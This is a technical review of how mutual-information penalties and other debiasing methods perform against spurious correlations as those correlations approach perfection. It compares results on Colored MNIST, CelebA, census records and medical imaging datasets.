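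Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature does not guarantee an improvement, even when the dataset is balanced. In their neural network experiments, removal lowered average accuracy, but the effect on individual groups ranged from a 7 per cent loss to a 30 per cent gain.

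## Experiments that locate where debiasing methods stop working

In the two-class example, the penalty's advantage shrinks as the correlation gets closer to perfect, but the calculation does not show where a real method stops beating ordinary training. Li and colleagues looked for that point in coloured digits, celebrity photographs and census records. In all three, the methods' advantage disappeared shortly before the correlation became perfect, though the reason is harder to establish.

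### Breaking points on Colored MNIST

Earlier papers had tested colour variances from 0.02 to 0.05, without explaining why they stopped at 0.02. Li and colleagues continued down to zero, where all images of a given digit have the same colour. At each variance, they trained LeNet-5, a small image network, 15 times with each method on 50,000 digits and tested it on 10,000 digits in random colours. All the methods clearly beat ordinary training at variances of 0.02 and above. Below that, their accuracy fell steeply, and at zero every network scored close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

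A method's breaking point is the largest variance (the weakest correlation) at which it is no longer significantly better than ordinary training. Li and colleagues located it with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of each method's runs that fell below each accuracy level. The test statistic is the largest gap between those shares in one direction.

| Method | Breaking point (colour variance) | p-value there | p-value at the next variance up |
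|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.723 |
| Ragonesi and colleagues (MINE) | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.540 |
| Kim and colleagues (adversary) | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.436 |
| EnD | 0.012 | 0.040 | 0.999 |

The first three methods appear in the same order as in their original papers, where CSAD was the most accurate at variance 0.02 and the adversary the least accurate. EnD and the adversary perform similarly at moderate variances, but their breaking points are far apart.

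The null hypothesis in the appendix is that the method is better than ordinary training, so a small p-value is evidence that the method is worse in at least part of the accuracy range. All 34 p-values at or below the four breaking points are under 0.05, whereas a method that equalled ordinary training would produce such a value about one time in 20. Taken at face value, the methods did some harm at or below their breaking points. A p-value of 0.436 is not evidence that the adversary helps, so a method may stop being measurably useful slightly above its breaking point.

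With 15 runs on each side, the exact test can produce only two p-values between 0.01 and 0.05: 0.013 and 0.038. The published table contains many others, such as 0.025 and 0.048, so the calculation must have differed from its description, perhaps in the number of runs. The breaking points are therefore approximate, but the error is probably small, because for every method the p-value rises from below 0.05 to at least 0.96 within two steps of 0.001.

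### Faces and census records at perfect correlation

In the CelebA experiment, the label was blond hair and the attribute was sex. Li and colleagues removed all blond men and all non-blond women from the 162,770 training images, which left 89,754 images in which sex determined the label, so H(Y|A) = 0. They trained a ResNet-18 five times with each method. The balanced test set had 180 photographs for each of the four combinations of hair colour and sex, 720 in total, so half were conflicting samples.

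For the Adult census data, the label was income and the attribute was again sex. Li and colleagues started with a balanced set of 7,076 records, replaced the conflicting records with the same number of aligned ones, and trained a three-layer network 25 times per method. The table shows accuracy in percent at perfect correlation.

| Method | CelebA, balanced | CelebA, conflicting | CelebA, I(Z;A) in nats | Adult, balanced | Adult, conflicting |
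|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.1 | 33.9 | 0.57 | 50.6 | 1.2 |
| Kim and colleagues (adversary) | 64.8 | 29.7 | 0.56 | 50.1 | 0.4 |
| CSAD | 63.2 | 29.1 | 0.55 | 50.8 | 1.4 |
| EnD | 66.5 | 31.3 | 0.57 | 50.6 | 1.2 |
| LfF | 64.4 | 30.5 | 0.57 | 50.3 | 0.8 |
| BCL | 65.3 | 33.4 | 0.56 | 50.8 | 0.5 |
| Domain-independent training | 66.8 | 33.9 | 0.55 | 50.6 | 0.7 |

On Adult, I(Z;A) was 0.69 nats for every method. A classifier that used only sex would get 50 per cent of the balanced set right and none of the conflicting samples, and every network trained on Adult scored very close to that. The networks trained on CelebA used more than sex alone, since they classified about a third of the conflicting photographs correctly. That is still worse than chance, and no method improved on ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

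Small differences between the methods mean little here. Half of the balanced set is aligned, so the accuracy on aligned photographs can be calculated from the two CelebA accuracies. For EnD, it comes to 101.7 per cent, which is impossible, so either the averages contain small errors or the two figures come from different evaluations.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in *SABAF* for 23 CelebA labels, including wavy hair, eyeglasses and smiling. When each label correlated perfectly with sex, ordinary training averaged 59.0 per cent on balanced test sets, and the six debiasing methods ranged from 54.7 to 59.7. On the original training images, where the correlations are weaker, all six beat ordinary training, averaging 78.4 to 81.1 per cent against 78.1, and they gained three to six points on conflicting samples.

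### What happens as the correlation weakens

To find breaking points on CelebA, Li and colleagues built 16 more training sets by adding conflicting photographs back in stages. The breaking point was H(Y|A) = 0.0204 nats for LfF, CSAD, BCL and domain-independent training, 0.0365 for the adversary and 0.0642 for EnD. These correspond to roughly 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 per cent conflicting images, or agreement rates of about 0.997, 0.994 and 0.988 in the running example.

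The lowest of these values is the first step away from perfect correlation. By this criterion, four of the six methods were useful again at the next step, where about 550 of the 90,000 photographs were conflicting. They therefore fail only in a narrow range, at least in a dataset of this size.

The methods did improve average accuracy over the whole range. Li and colleagues report the area under each accuracy curve, and dividing that area by the width of the range gives the average. Ordinary training averaged about 70.5 per cent on the balanced test set as the CelebA training data ranged from perfect correlation to the original data, while the six methods averaged between 76.5 and 79.5 per cent. The gains on Adult were smaller, from an average of 68.2 per cent with ordinary training to between 70.0 and 71.4 per cent with the methods.

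The real datasets that Li and colleagues cite as strongly biased are mostly far from this region. In CelebA, for example, about 20 per cent of the photographs conflict with the rule that women wear heavy make-up and men do not. In a diabetes dataset with 768 patients, where age is supposed to be the shortcut, 148 of the 500 people without the disease belong to the older group. Small datasets are still a concern, because one per cent of 768 patients is only about eight people.

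Li and colleagues divide the CelebA and Adult curves into three phases:

1. Between perfect correlation and the breaking point, the methods do not reduce I(Z;A). Li and colleagues suggest that label accuracy wins the trade-off, most likely because it has the larger weight in the training objective.
2. Around the breaking point, I(Z;A) begins to fall. They argue that the bound on label information is now loose enough for a method to remove some of the attribute without losing accuracy.
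3. At weaker correlations, I(Z;A) falls further below its value under ordinary training, and accuracy approaches the best attainable level.

The phases describe the curves well. The explanation for the first one remains a conjecture, because the experiments did not vary the weights.

### Why the mutual information column cannot reveal a shortcut

Li and colleagues conclude from the I(Z;A) figures at perfect correlation that no method effectively removed the bias, but those figures would have been the same if a method had succeeded.

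In the CelebA training set without conflicting images, "blond" and "woman" describe the same photographs. A representation that determines hair colour therefore also determines sex, and its I(Z;A) equals the entropy of sex in that set, which is 0.57 nats because about a quarter of the photographs show women. An ideal hair classifier that used no other feature of the face would have this same I(Z;A), as would a network that used only sex. In Adult, where the two groups are equal in size, the entropy of sex is 0.69 nats.

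A value near the maximum thus shows only that the network fits its training labels. The small reductions in the table are no more informative. The largest is 0.02 nats, and MINE, the estimator used here, had errors at least that large when Foresti and colleagues tested it on features of real photographs.

The accuracies distinguish the two cases, because the ideal hair classifier would get nearly all the conflicting photographs right. The networks got only 29 to 34 per cent of them right, which is good evidence that they used the shortcut and is enough by itself to support the conclusion that the methods failed at perfect correlation.

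At weaker correlations, I(Z;A) on training data becomes partly informative, but it should be compared with I(Y;A) rather than zero. An accurate classifier cannot go below I(Y;A), so only the excess can indicate reliance on the attribute. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that an accurate model's predictions must share a lot of information with the attribute on biased training data. It therefore defines bias on an unbiased test set, as a difference between the predictions' mutual information with the attribute and the true label's mutual information with the attribute. When attribute and label are unrelated in the test data, the ideal classifier scores zero and a classifier that copies the attribute scores the maximum.

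### Correct-N-Contrast at 99.5 and 99.9 per cent

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, measured mutual information on test data in this way. They grouped the digits into five classes of two and gave each class its own colour. In the main experiment, 99.5 per cent of the training images had their class's colour, and the rest were coloured at random. All the test digits had random colours.

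CNC first trains an ordinary network, whose predictions mostly follow the colour. A second network then learns to give similar features to images of the same class that the first network predicted differently. It also learns to separate images of different classes that received the same prediction from the first network. The method needs no attribute labels for training, and its loss has no mutual information term.

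| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| LfF | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5 | 90.2 |
| CNC | 77.4 | 90.9 |
| Group DRO (uses attribute labels) | 78.5 | 90.6 |

With five classes, ordinary training did no better than chance. Just Train Twice (JTT) reached 90 per cent on average by training again with extra copies of the images that a first network got wrong, even though at most about 240 of the 48,000 images were conflicting. The correlation in this dataset was therefore strong enough to make ordinary training fail, but not strong enough to make the task impossible. LfF's failure is consistent with this explanation, because LfF also works by reweighting and has no marginal penalty that could conflict with the label.

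Zhang and colleagues also raised the correlation to 99.9 per cent, which leaves fewer than 50 conflicting images. CNC and JTT kept high worst-group accuracy where ordinary training failed, and CNC did better than JTT when the correlation was above 99 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, only CNC's representation contained more information about the class than about the colour. JTT's representation contained slightly more class information than CNC's, but also much more colour information.

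Zhang and colleagues estimated the information about an attribute by fitting a logistic regression that predicts it from the test representations, then comparing the predicted probabilities with the attribute's overall frequencies. This estimate may miss some dependence because it captures only information that a linear classifier can use. They compared several versions of the contrastive training on Waterbirds, where the background is the spurious attribute and the test set pairs each type of bird equally often with land and water.

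| Version of the training | Worst-group accuracy | Estimated I(Z;A) |
|---|---|---|
| CNC | 88.5 | 0.002 |
| Separates images by first network's prediction only | 86.1 | 0.016 |
| Separates images by class only | 82.2 | 0.160 |
| Standard contrastive training by class | 62.3 | 0.484 |
| Minimises distances within a class directly | 88.9 | 0.327 |

In the first four rows, lower mutual information goes with higher worst-group accuracy, so measuring it on balanced data can be a useful guide. The version in the last row is an exception, with the highest worst-group accuracy in the table even though its features still contain a lot of information about the background. Its classifier head evidently made little harmful use of that information. So even on balanced data, I(Z;A) measures the information a classifier could use, which may differ from what it does use.

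These results do not directly contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the datasets and methods differ. Zhang and colleagues also chose their settings using validation images with random colours and known attributes, which someone with only correlated data would not have.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an adversary that used attributes inferred from an ordinary network's predictions. With the adversary, worst-group accuracy was 37.4 per cent on Waterbirds, compared with 62.6 per cent for ordinary training, and 28.1 per cent on CelebA, compared with 47.7 per cent. Both datasets have a larger share of conflicting samples than the CelebA training sets on which Li and colleagues' methods failed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the adversary aligned the two backgrounds without regard to class, which is the weakness of a marginal penalty.

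### Other results from 2024 to 2026

Nobody appears to have directly replicated or rebutted Li and colleagues' breaking points in 2025 or 2026. A related experiment suggests that debiasing can still work just below perfect correlation. *BAdd* (2024) compares its method with nine others on digits with coloured backgrounds, and finds that its advantage over ordinary training is especially large when 99.9 per cent of the backgrounds match the digit.

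*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports better results than existing methods when the spurious attribute and the label are perfectly correlated, but its method edits photographs to create the missing conflicting samples.

Debiasing can also do harm when the spurious attribute and the label are not perfectly correlated. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) finds that most methods do worse than no debiasing on UrbanCars, an image benchmark. The methods in that comparison are not given the spurious attribute, so the result is stronger evidence about debiasing in general than about mutual information penalties.

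### Whether the bound explains the breaking points

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the bound I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A). At perfect correlation on CelebA, the methods left I(Z;A) at about 0.57 nats, which matches the label's entropy, so the bound still allowed Z to carry nearly all the information about the label. The bound explains why no accurate network could have had a low I(Z;A), but not why these networks classified conflicting photographs badly.

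*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) gives a related proof that, when test and training data have the same distribution, a fair representation cannot remove the sensitive information without harming performance. Li and colleagues deliberately break that condition by using balanced test sets.

The pattern across methods also suggests that the bound is not the main cause. CSAD, which penalises mutual information, stopped working at the same point on CelebA as LfF and domain-independent training, which do not. If the methods failed because removing the attribute also removed the label, the two without such a penalty should have kept working at stronger correlations. All of these methods need samples in which the attribute conflicts with the label. However, the steps between training sets were coarse and could hide small differences between methods.

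Li and colleagues report that four methods that generate extra photographs with the attribute changed did no better. When trained only on the perfectly correlated CelebA images, they reached 63.4 to 66.8 per cent accuracy, against 66.1 for ordinary training. With the original images, they reached 82.7 to 88.8, against 75.9. These methods also lack a mutual information penalty, but in the first test they too had to learn from data in which the attribute perfectly predicted the label.

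Sex perfectly predicted each of the 23 CelebA labels in the training data, so H(Y|A) was zero for all of them. With ordinary training, accuracy on conflicting samples was 4.9 per cent for big lips, 33.9 per cent for blond hair and 90.4 per cent for eyeglasses. Since the correlation was the same for every label, these differences probably come from how easy each label is to learn compared with sex. Glasses are easy to see, and a network can learn to detect them even when it could fit the training data using sex alone.

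Ordinary training also gets worse as conflicting samples disappear. On Colored MNIST, the debiasing methods and the ordinary network all end near chance, so their accuracy curves have to meet. The breaking point is where they meet, so it depends on how quickly the ordinary network declines as well as how quickly the method does.

Li and colleagues took all hyperparameters from the original papers and did not adjust them to the strength of the correlation. In the two-class example, the useful range of λ shrinks as the correlation gets stronger, so a weight that works at a moderate correlation can fail at a stronger one even if another weight would work. Retuning might move some of the breaking points, except at perfect correlation, where no value of λ favours the core feature. Fixed settings are still a fair test of what a practitioner could expect without balanced validation data.

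In *SABAF*, Li and colleagues propose an explanation based on optimisation. Early in training, the classifier relies on only a few features. A penalty can then remove information that the classifier does not yet use but would need later, and training gets stuck. This could happen at any correlation, but it would do most damage when the classifier first learns a very reliable shortcut.

When only a few hundred training samples conflict with the shortcut, a network can memorise them instead of learning to use the core feature. Its representation may still contain that feature. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) starts from the premise that an ordinarily trained encoder often retains enough core information even when its classifier uses the shortcut. If that also holds where debiasing methods stop working, the problem is that the classifier head lacks a signal for which features to use, and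 conflicting samples provide that signal.

The conflict between the penalty and the label probably accounts for some of the harm. Across the 23 labels at perfect correlation, the adversary scored 3.2 points lower than ordinary training and CSAD scored 4.4 lower, while BCL and domain-independent training scored slightly higher. A penalty on every feature that predicts the label would be expected to cause such losses. But LfF lost 2.9 points without such a penalty, so the conflict cannot be the only source of harm.

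Li and colleagues' training sets cannot show whether the bound or a scarcity of conflicting samples causes the failure, because the number of conflicting samples and H(Y|A) always rise together. A cleaner experiment would hold H(Y|A) fixed and vary the size of the training set. The bound depends only on the proportions, so if it is the cause, the breaking point should not change. If scarcity is the cause, a larger set with more conflicting samples should move the breaking point closer to perfect correlation.

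## Experiments where penalties help most under strong correlation

Researchers in medical imaging have reported seemingly opposite results. In some of their experiments, a penalty helps little when the attribute and label agree in 80 per cent of the training images but helps a lot when they agree in 98 per cent. Most of their methods also differ from those Li and colleagues tested, because they give the attribute its own part of the representation instead of trying to remove it.

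### A separate place for the attribute

In *Avoiding shortcut-learning by mutual information minimization in deep learning-based MR image processing*, Fay, Yang and colleagues used 8,326 brain scans from two large health studies, UK Biobank and the German National Cohort. In one task, the label was the person's sex and the spurious attribute was the study the scan came from. In the training data, 90 per cent of the women's scans came from UK Biobank and 90 per cent of the men's came from the German study.

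Their encoder produces a list of features and splits it in half. The first half, z1, has to predict the label. The second half, z2, has to predict the attribute, which medical papers usually call the confounder. Training minimises

label loss + attribute loss + λ · I(z1;z2)

where MINE, the neural estimator that compares true pairs with shuffled ones, supplies the last term. The attribute loss makes the encoder keep information about the attribute in z2, and the penalty discourages it from repeating that information in z1. The final prediction of the label uses only z1.

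The penalty still conflicts with the label after the split. If z2 determines the attribute, I(z1;z2) is at least as large as I(z1;A). In the running example at q = 0.95, a perfect split puts the class in z1 and the colour in z2, and still incurs a penalty of 0.714λ bits. An encoder that puts colour in both halves has a penalty of λ bits and a label loss of 0.286 bits. The objective therefore favours the right solution by the same margin as an exact marginal penalty.

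On test data with the correlation reversed, accuracy fell by 15 per cent without the penalty and by less than 0.1 per cent with it. Fay and colleagues also checked whether each half could predict the other half's target. Accuracy on this check was about 63 per cent without the penalty and 54 per cent with it, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Fay, Cobos and colleagues (2023) tested the design on five datasets in a longer paper, *Avoiding Shortcut-Learning by Mutual Information Minimization in Deep Learning-Based Image Processing*.

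### A benchmark on digits, X-rays and retinal scans

Müller and Berens compared several penalties on this split design, following a smaller preliminary study. They used three datasets:

- **Digits.** The label was low or high digit, as in the running example, and the attribute was thin or thick handwriting.
- **Chest X-rays.** The label was pleural effusion and the attribute was the patient's sex.
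- **Retinal scans.** The label was drusen, which are deposits under the retina. The attribute was artificial, a filter that removes a narrow band of spatial frequencies to imitate noise from a scanner.

In each dataset, the attribute matched the label in 95 per cent of the training images. Müller and Berens trained every method five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the training data for validation, and kept each patient's images on the same side of the split. They tested each network on the original test set and on balanced and inverted versions of it.

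They report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, in per cent. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUROC below 50 means the ranking is wrong more often than right.

Besides MINE, the comparison includes distance correlation and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Distance correlation measures how far apart each pair of images in a batch is in z1 and in z2, then calculates how closely the two sets of distances correlate. It needs no second network. The adversary uses gradient reversal on a single undivided representation. Rebalancing samples rare combinations of label and attribute more often. Ordinary training here means the split network without a penalty, so it also had the attribute labels.

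| Method | Digits, balanced | Digits, inverted | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, inverted | Retina, balanced | Retina, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95 | 88 | 79 | 46 | 92 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 97 | 88 | 84 | 96 | 90 |
| Adversary | 97 | 96 | 83 | 64 | 97 | 93 |
| Adversary and rebalancing | 97 | 96 | 85 | 72 | 97 | 92 |
| Distance correlation | 96 | 92 | 79 | 49 | 95 | 88 |
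| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 | 98 | 88 | 85 | 99 | 98 |
| MINE | 96 | 98 | 88 | 85 | 97 | 97 |
| MINE and rebalancing | 96 | 97 | 86 | 84 | 98 | 97 |
| MMD | 96 | 91 | 74 | 49 | 94 | 82 |
| MMD and rebalancing | 97 | 97 | 82 | 77 | 97 | 93 |

The methods differ most clearly on the X-rays. On the inverted set, MINE gained 39 points over ordinary training, the adversary gained 18, and distance correlation alone gained only 3.

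Rebalancing alone scored 84, against 85 for MINE. The standard deviations across the five runs were 5 and 3 points, so the two are effectively equal. Distance correlation combined with rebalancing also reached 85, but on the X-rays nearly all of that gain came from the rebalancing. The combination looks better on the retinal scans, where it scored 98 on the inverted set and rebalancing alone scored 90, with a standard deviation of 9. Müller and Berens recommend the combination as the most consistent method overall.

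Testing only on the original sets would have hidden most of these differences. Every method scored between 96 and 99 on the original digits, and 98 or 99 on the original retinal scans, none of which had the filter.

### Information that remained in z1

Müller and Berens also tested how well z1 revealed the attribute on the balanced test data by predicting each image's attribute from the 30 images with the most similar z1. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions in per cent, where 50 is ideal.

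| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80 | 85 | 84 |
| Rebalancing | 84 | 67 | 80 |
| Adversary | 59 | 69 | 76 |
| Distance correlation | 64 | 76 | 77 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 52 | 54 | 55 |
| MINE | 48 | 52 | 53 |
| MMD | 72 | 82 | 88 |
| MMD and rebalancing | 98 | 60 | 96 |

With ordinary training, the half of the X-ray representation meant for the diagnosis predicted the patient's sex more accurately than the disease, for which its accuracy was only 68 per cent. Training with MINE reduced the accuracy for sex almost to chance and raised the accuracy for the disease to 80 per cent.

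Rebalancing also shows that a representation can contain information that barely affects the prediction. On the digits, rebalancing left slightly more information about handwriting thickness in z1 than ordinary training did, yet the model scored 97 on the inverted test set because the classifier head had learned to use little of that information. Good performance on this test therefore did not require removing thickness from the representation, though removing it may still help if somebody later trains a new head.

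Müller and Berens suggest that MMD did badly because such measures are sensitive to the distribution of the features. A simpler explanation is that their formula does not measure dependence. It compares the overall distributions of values in z1 and z2, so it would be close to zero even if the two halves were exact copies. This could also explain why the attribute could be recovered almost perfectly from z1 in two of the datasets when they combined MMD with rebalancing.

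### Stronger correlations and the cost of training

Müller and Berens then varied the agreement rate in training, up to 98 per cent, and measured each method's gain over ordinary training on the inverted test set.

On the digits, no method gained much at agreement rates up to 85 per cent. At 95 per cent, most gained 5 to 10 points. At 98 per cent, MINE and rebalancing gained 25 to 30 points, as did rebalancing combined with distance correlation, MINE or MMD. Distance correlation and MMD alone gained about 10. On the retinal scans, gains appeared at around 90 to 93 per cent agreement and reached 40 to 50 points at 98 per cent.

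The pattern was less regular on the X-rays. Several methods already helped at 70 to 85 per cent agreement. The adversary without rebalancing got worse above 90 per cent, although it still beat ordinary training at 95. With rebalancing, it remained stable up to 98 per cent. The adversary was also competitive on the retinal scans at 95 per cent, but not at 98.

MINE took much longer to converge than ordinary training: 501 minutes versus 1 on the digits, 52 versus 6 on the X-rays, and 76 versus 5 on the retinal scans. Most of the extra time goes into training the estimator on many more batches after each encoder update. On the X-rays, rebalancing performed about as well as MINE and took 2 minutes. Distance correlation with rebalancing took 3 minutes on the digits, 3 on the X-rays and 10 on the retinal scans.

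### Two or more attributes

A dataset can have several shortcuts, and a network that cannot use one may use another. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extends the split design to several attributes, each with its own part of the representation. It estimates one mutual information value between the label's features and all the attribute features together.

In the first experiment, the label was the age group of the person in a brain scan, and the attributes were sex and the study the scan came from. In the second, the label was pleural effusion on a chest X-ray, and the attributes were sex and age. Each attribute agreed with the label in 90 per cent of the training images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "same" means test data with the same correlation as the training data.

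| Method | Brain, same | Brain, inverted | Brain, balanced | X-rays, same | X-rays, inverted | X-rays, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3 | 27.2 | 70.2 | 82.6 | 42.6 | 64.0 |
| Rebalancing | 91.8 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 77.7 | 70.3 | 76.4 |
| Distance correlation | 96.2 | 41.7 | 73.4 | 87.8 | 42.2 | 69.0 |
| MINE, one attribute at a time | 74.4 | 45.7 | 58.9 | 87.2 | 51.0 | 71.4 |
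| MIMM-X | 84.2 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 86.3 | 70.4 | 76.5 |

When only one attribute was penalised, the model could still use the other as a shortcut, and accuracy on the inverted sets stayed near or below chance. MIMM-X did much better, but so did rebalancing, which was almost as accurate as MIMM-X on the inverted sets and 4.7 points more accurate on the balanced brain scans. Fay and colleagues point out that rebalancing enlarged the brain-scan training set by 224 per cent.

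A third experiment correlated only sex with pleural effusion and left the patients' ages and other lung diseases as they occurred in the data. Accuracy on the inverted set was 57.4 per cent with ordinary training, 69.4 with rebalancing and 70.2 with MIMM-X.

The mutual information penalty did not produce these results by itself. MIMM-X also adjusts the loss weights during training, so that tasks with a higher loss count for more, and learns a weight for each attribute's features. With neither addition, accuracy on the brain scans was 46.3 per cent on data with the training correlation and 54.0 per cent on inverted data, so the network had learned almost nothing about age. With only the learned attribute weights, the network relied on the shortcut and scored 94.2 and 33.2. With only the adjusted loss weights, it scored 85.6 and 74.2.

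The collapse to chance may have come from too large a penalty, since Fay and colleagues used λ = 1.5. In the two-class calculation with one attribute at q = 0.9, a constant representation becomes the better solution only when λ exceeds 1.88. Two attributes can provide more information about the label than one. If each agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other, they provide 0.742 bits together, and the threshold drops to 1/0.742, or about 1.35, which is below the value used. Giving more weight to the harder task would counteract the collapse, as the adjusted loss weights did. This explanation is tentative because the calculation assumes an exact estimate of mutual information.

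### How these results fit with the breaking points

Müller and Berens's sweep ended at 98 per cent agreement between the shortcut and the label, which left 2 per cent of the training images in conflict with the shortcut. In Li and colleagues' CelebA experiments, the methods stopped helping when that share fell to about 0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 per cent, depending on the method. The sweep therefore did not test a correlation as strong as those at which Li and colleagues' methods stopped helping.

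In the two-class calculation, 98 per cent agreement is also on the safer side. With λ = 1, the core feature's advantage over the attribute is 0.573 bits at 95 per cent agreement, 0.283 bits at 98 per cent, and only 0.059 bits at 99.7 per cent, which corresponds to the strongest of the CelebA breaking points.

The gains also grow partly because ordinary training gets worse, so a method's gain can increase even while its own score falls. An AUROC cannot exceed 100, so a gain of 40 to 50 points on the retinal scans means that ordinary training scored at most 50 to 60 at 98 per cent agreement, down from 74 at 95 per cent.

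Li and colleagues report a similar gap in *SABAF*. Accuracy on conflicting photographs, averaged across all the CelebA training sets, was about 49 per cent with ordinary training and between 61 and 68 per cent with the six debiasing methods.

The experiments suggest that a penalty helps little under a weak correlation, helps more as ordinary training starts to fail, and stops helping as the correlation becomes perfect. This pattern is an inference from different datasets and methods, because Müller and Berens did not test the split representation at correlations above 98 per cent. The lack of benefit at perfect correlation is more certain, because an encoder that puts colour in z1 and shape in z2 then gets the same loss as one that does the reverse.

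Müller and Berens found that z1 contained almost no information about the attribute after training with MINE, while Li and colleagues found that I(Z;A) remained high. Müller and Berens measured this on balanced test data, but Li and colleagues used training data, where every accurate classifier has a high I(Z;A) if the correlation is strong.

Both findings can be true of the same network. When the attribute agrees with the label in 95 per cent of the training data, a classifier whose output is independent of the attribute is right on at most 55 per cent of that data. Suppose a classifier is right for 80 per cent of the patients in each combination of disease and sex, which is close to what the nearest-neighbour test found for MINE on the X-rays. Its predictions contain no information about sex on balanced data, but they contain 0.22 bits on the training data, where it predicts the disease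 for 77 per cent of one sex and 23 per cent of the other.

The MIMM-X results allow a more direct check, because Fay and colleagues report accuracy on data with the training correlation. When sex and age group agree in 90 per cent of cases, a classifier whose predictions are independent of sex can be at most 60 per cent accurate. MIMM-X reached 84.2 per cent on the brain scans. If both sexes were equally common, the share of people it classified as old must have differed between men and women by at least 48 percentage points. The features used to predict age were therefore far from independent of sex in such data, even though they contained almost no information about sex in balanced data.

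The penalty seems to have worked by raising the loss more when the model used the attribute than when it used the core feature, without ever reaching marginal independence. This too is an inference, since both papers measured the separation of features only on balanced data.

Other differences between the studies may matter. Müller and Berens selected hyperparameters separately for each dataset and method, whereas Li and colleagues kept the settings from the original papers. Li and colleagues did not test Ragonesi and colleagues' MINE penalty on CelebA or Adult. Müller and Berens gave each half of the representation only two dimensions, which should make mutual information easier to estimate. None of these experiments varied these choices one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

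### When regularisation suppresses useful features

*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies simpler penalties, which shrink the weights a model gives to its features. These penalties do not measure mutual information, so the results apply to the methods above only by analogy. But the results show how a penalty can remove a real cause and keep the shortcut.

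The model uses known causes of the outcome, causes that nobody has identified in advance, and shortcuts. It cannot tell the unidentified causes from the shortcuts, so the penalty has to cover both. In one synthetic dataset, the outcome is

Y = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂

where C₁ and C₂ are known causes and U₁ and U₂ are unidentified ones. In the training data, the shortcut is S = −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, so the formula 4C₁ + S predicts the outcome just as well. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute weights on the U features and S. It charges 3 for the true formula and 1 for the formula with the shortcut, and so favours the shortcut. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, spreads the weight over S and the real causes. Both models fail on the test data, where S is random.

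Hong and colleagues also varied the training correlation between the shortcut and an unidentified cause. At a correlation of about 0.41, the mean squared error on test data was 0.24 with no penalty, 0.24 with L1, 1.48 with L2 and 5.89 with EYE, a penalty that combines L1 and L2 terms. L2 and EYE made the model worse even though the correlation was far from perfect.

One penalty worked throughout the synthetic tests, with a test error of 0.0002 in the same comparison. It penalises a feature more heavily when the feature's estimated causal effect on the outcome is small. However, Hong and colleagues set the estimated effects by hand, at 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, so this penalty, unlike the others, relied on knowing which feature was the shortcut.

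Mutual information penalties also use attribute labels to identify what to remove, but a large enough penalty weight λ still suppresses the core feature too. Hong and colleagues observed a similar trade-off in a task where the model judged whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, and negation words were the shortcut. Penalties strong enough to reduce the model's reliance on those words also reduced its predictive performance.

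Hong and colleagues found that the penalties worked on coloured digits at suitable strengths, even though colour matched the class in every training image. This does not contradict the limit at perfect correlation, because they had obtained the known features from a separate network trained on digits in random colours.

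## Penalising dependence within each class

A conditional penalty replaces I(Z;A) in the training objective with I(Z;A|Y), the dependence that remains among samples of the same class:

task loss + λ · I(Z;A|Y)

The ideal classifier gives the same output for every image in a class, so its within-class penalty is zero at any correlation strength. The table compares the two penalties, in bits, for the two-class example, with h = H(Y|A) as before. Classes and colours are equally common in that example, so H(A|Y) is also h.

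| Representation | Task loss | Conditional penalty | Total | Total with the marginal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature (Z = Y) | 0 | 0 | 0 | λ(1 − h) |
| Attribute (Z = A) | h | λh | (1 + λ)h | h + λ |
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The core feature's advantage over the attribute is (1 + λ)h with either penalty. With the marginal penalty, the constant scores better than the core feature once λ exceeds 1/(1 − h), which limits the core feature's advantage over the attribute to 0.17 bits at q = 0.99. With the conditional penalty, the core feature incurs no penalty at any λ, so it always scores better than the constant. Setting λ = 10 at q = 0.99 gives it an advantage of 0.89 bits over the attribute.

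For any representation that determines the label, I(Z;A) = I(Y;A) + I(Z;A|Y). The data fix I(Y;A), so the marginal and conditional penalties differ only by a constant while the encoder keeps all the label information. The difference stops being constant when the encoder starts to lose some of that information. This may be why marginal penalties did well in the medical experiments, where the correlations were moderate and the networks never came close to marginal independence.

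### Two correlated sources

Funke and colleagues compare the penalties on a problem with an exact solution. Two normally distributed quantities, s₁ and s₂, have a correlation of 0.8 in training and 0 at test. The model has to recover both from a noisy measurement of each, x₁ and x₂. The published results correspond to noise with a tenth of the variance of each quantity. If s₁ is the label and s₂ the attribute, then x₁ is the core feature and x₂ is the shortcut.

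The representation has two parts, z₁ for predicting s₁ and z₂ for predicting s₂. The marginal version requires I(z₁;z₂) = 0. The conditional version requires both I(z₁;z₂|s₁) = 0 and I(z₁;z₂|s₂) = 0.

| Constraint | Variance explained in training (%) | Variance explained at test (%) | Weight on a source's own measurement | Weight on the other measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 87.6 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
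| Marginal | 69.8 | 65.0 | 1.07 | −0.46 |
| Conditional | 90.9 | 90.9 | 1 | 0 |

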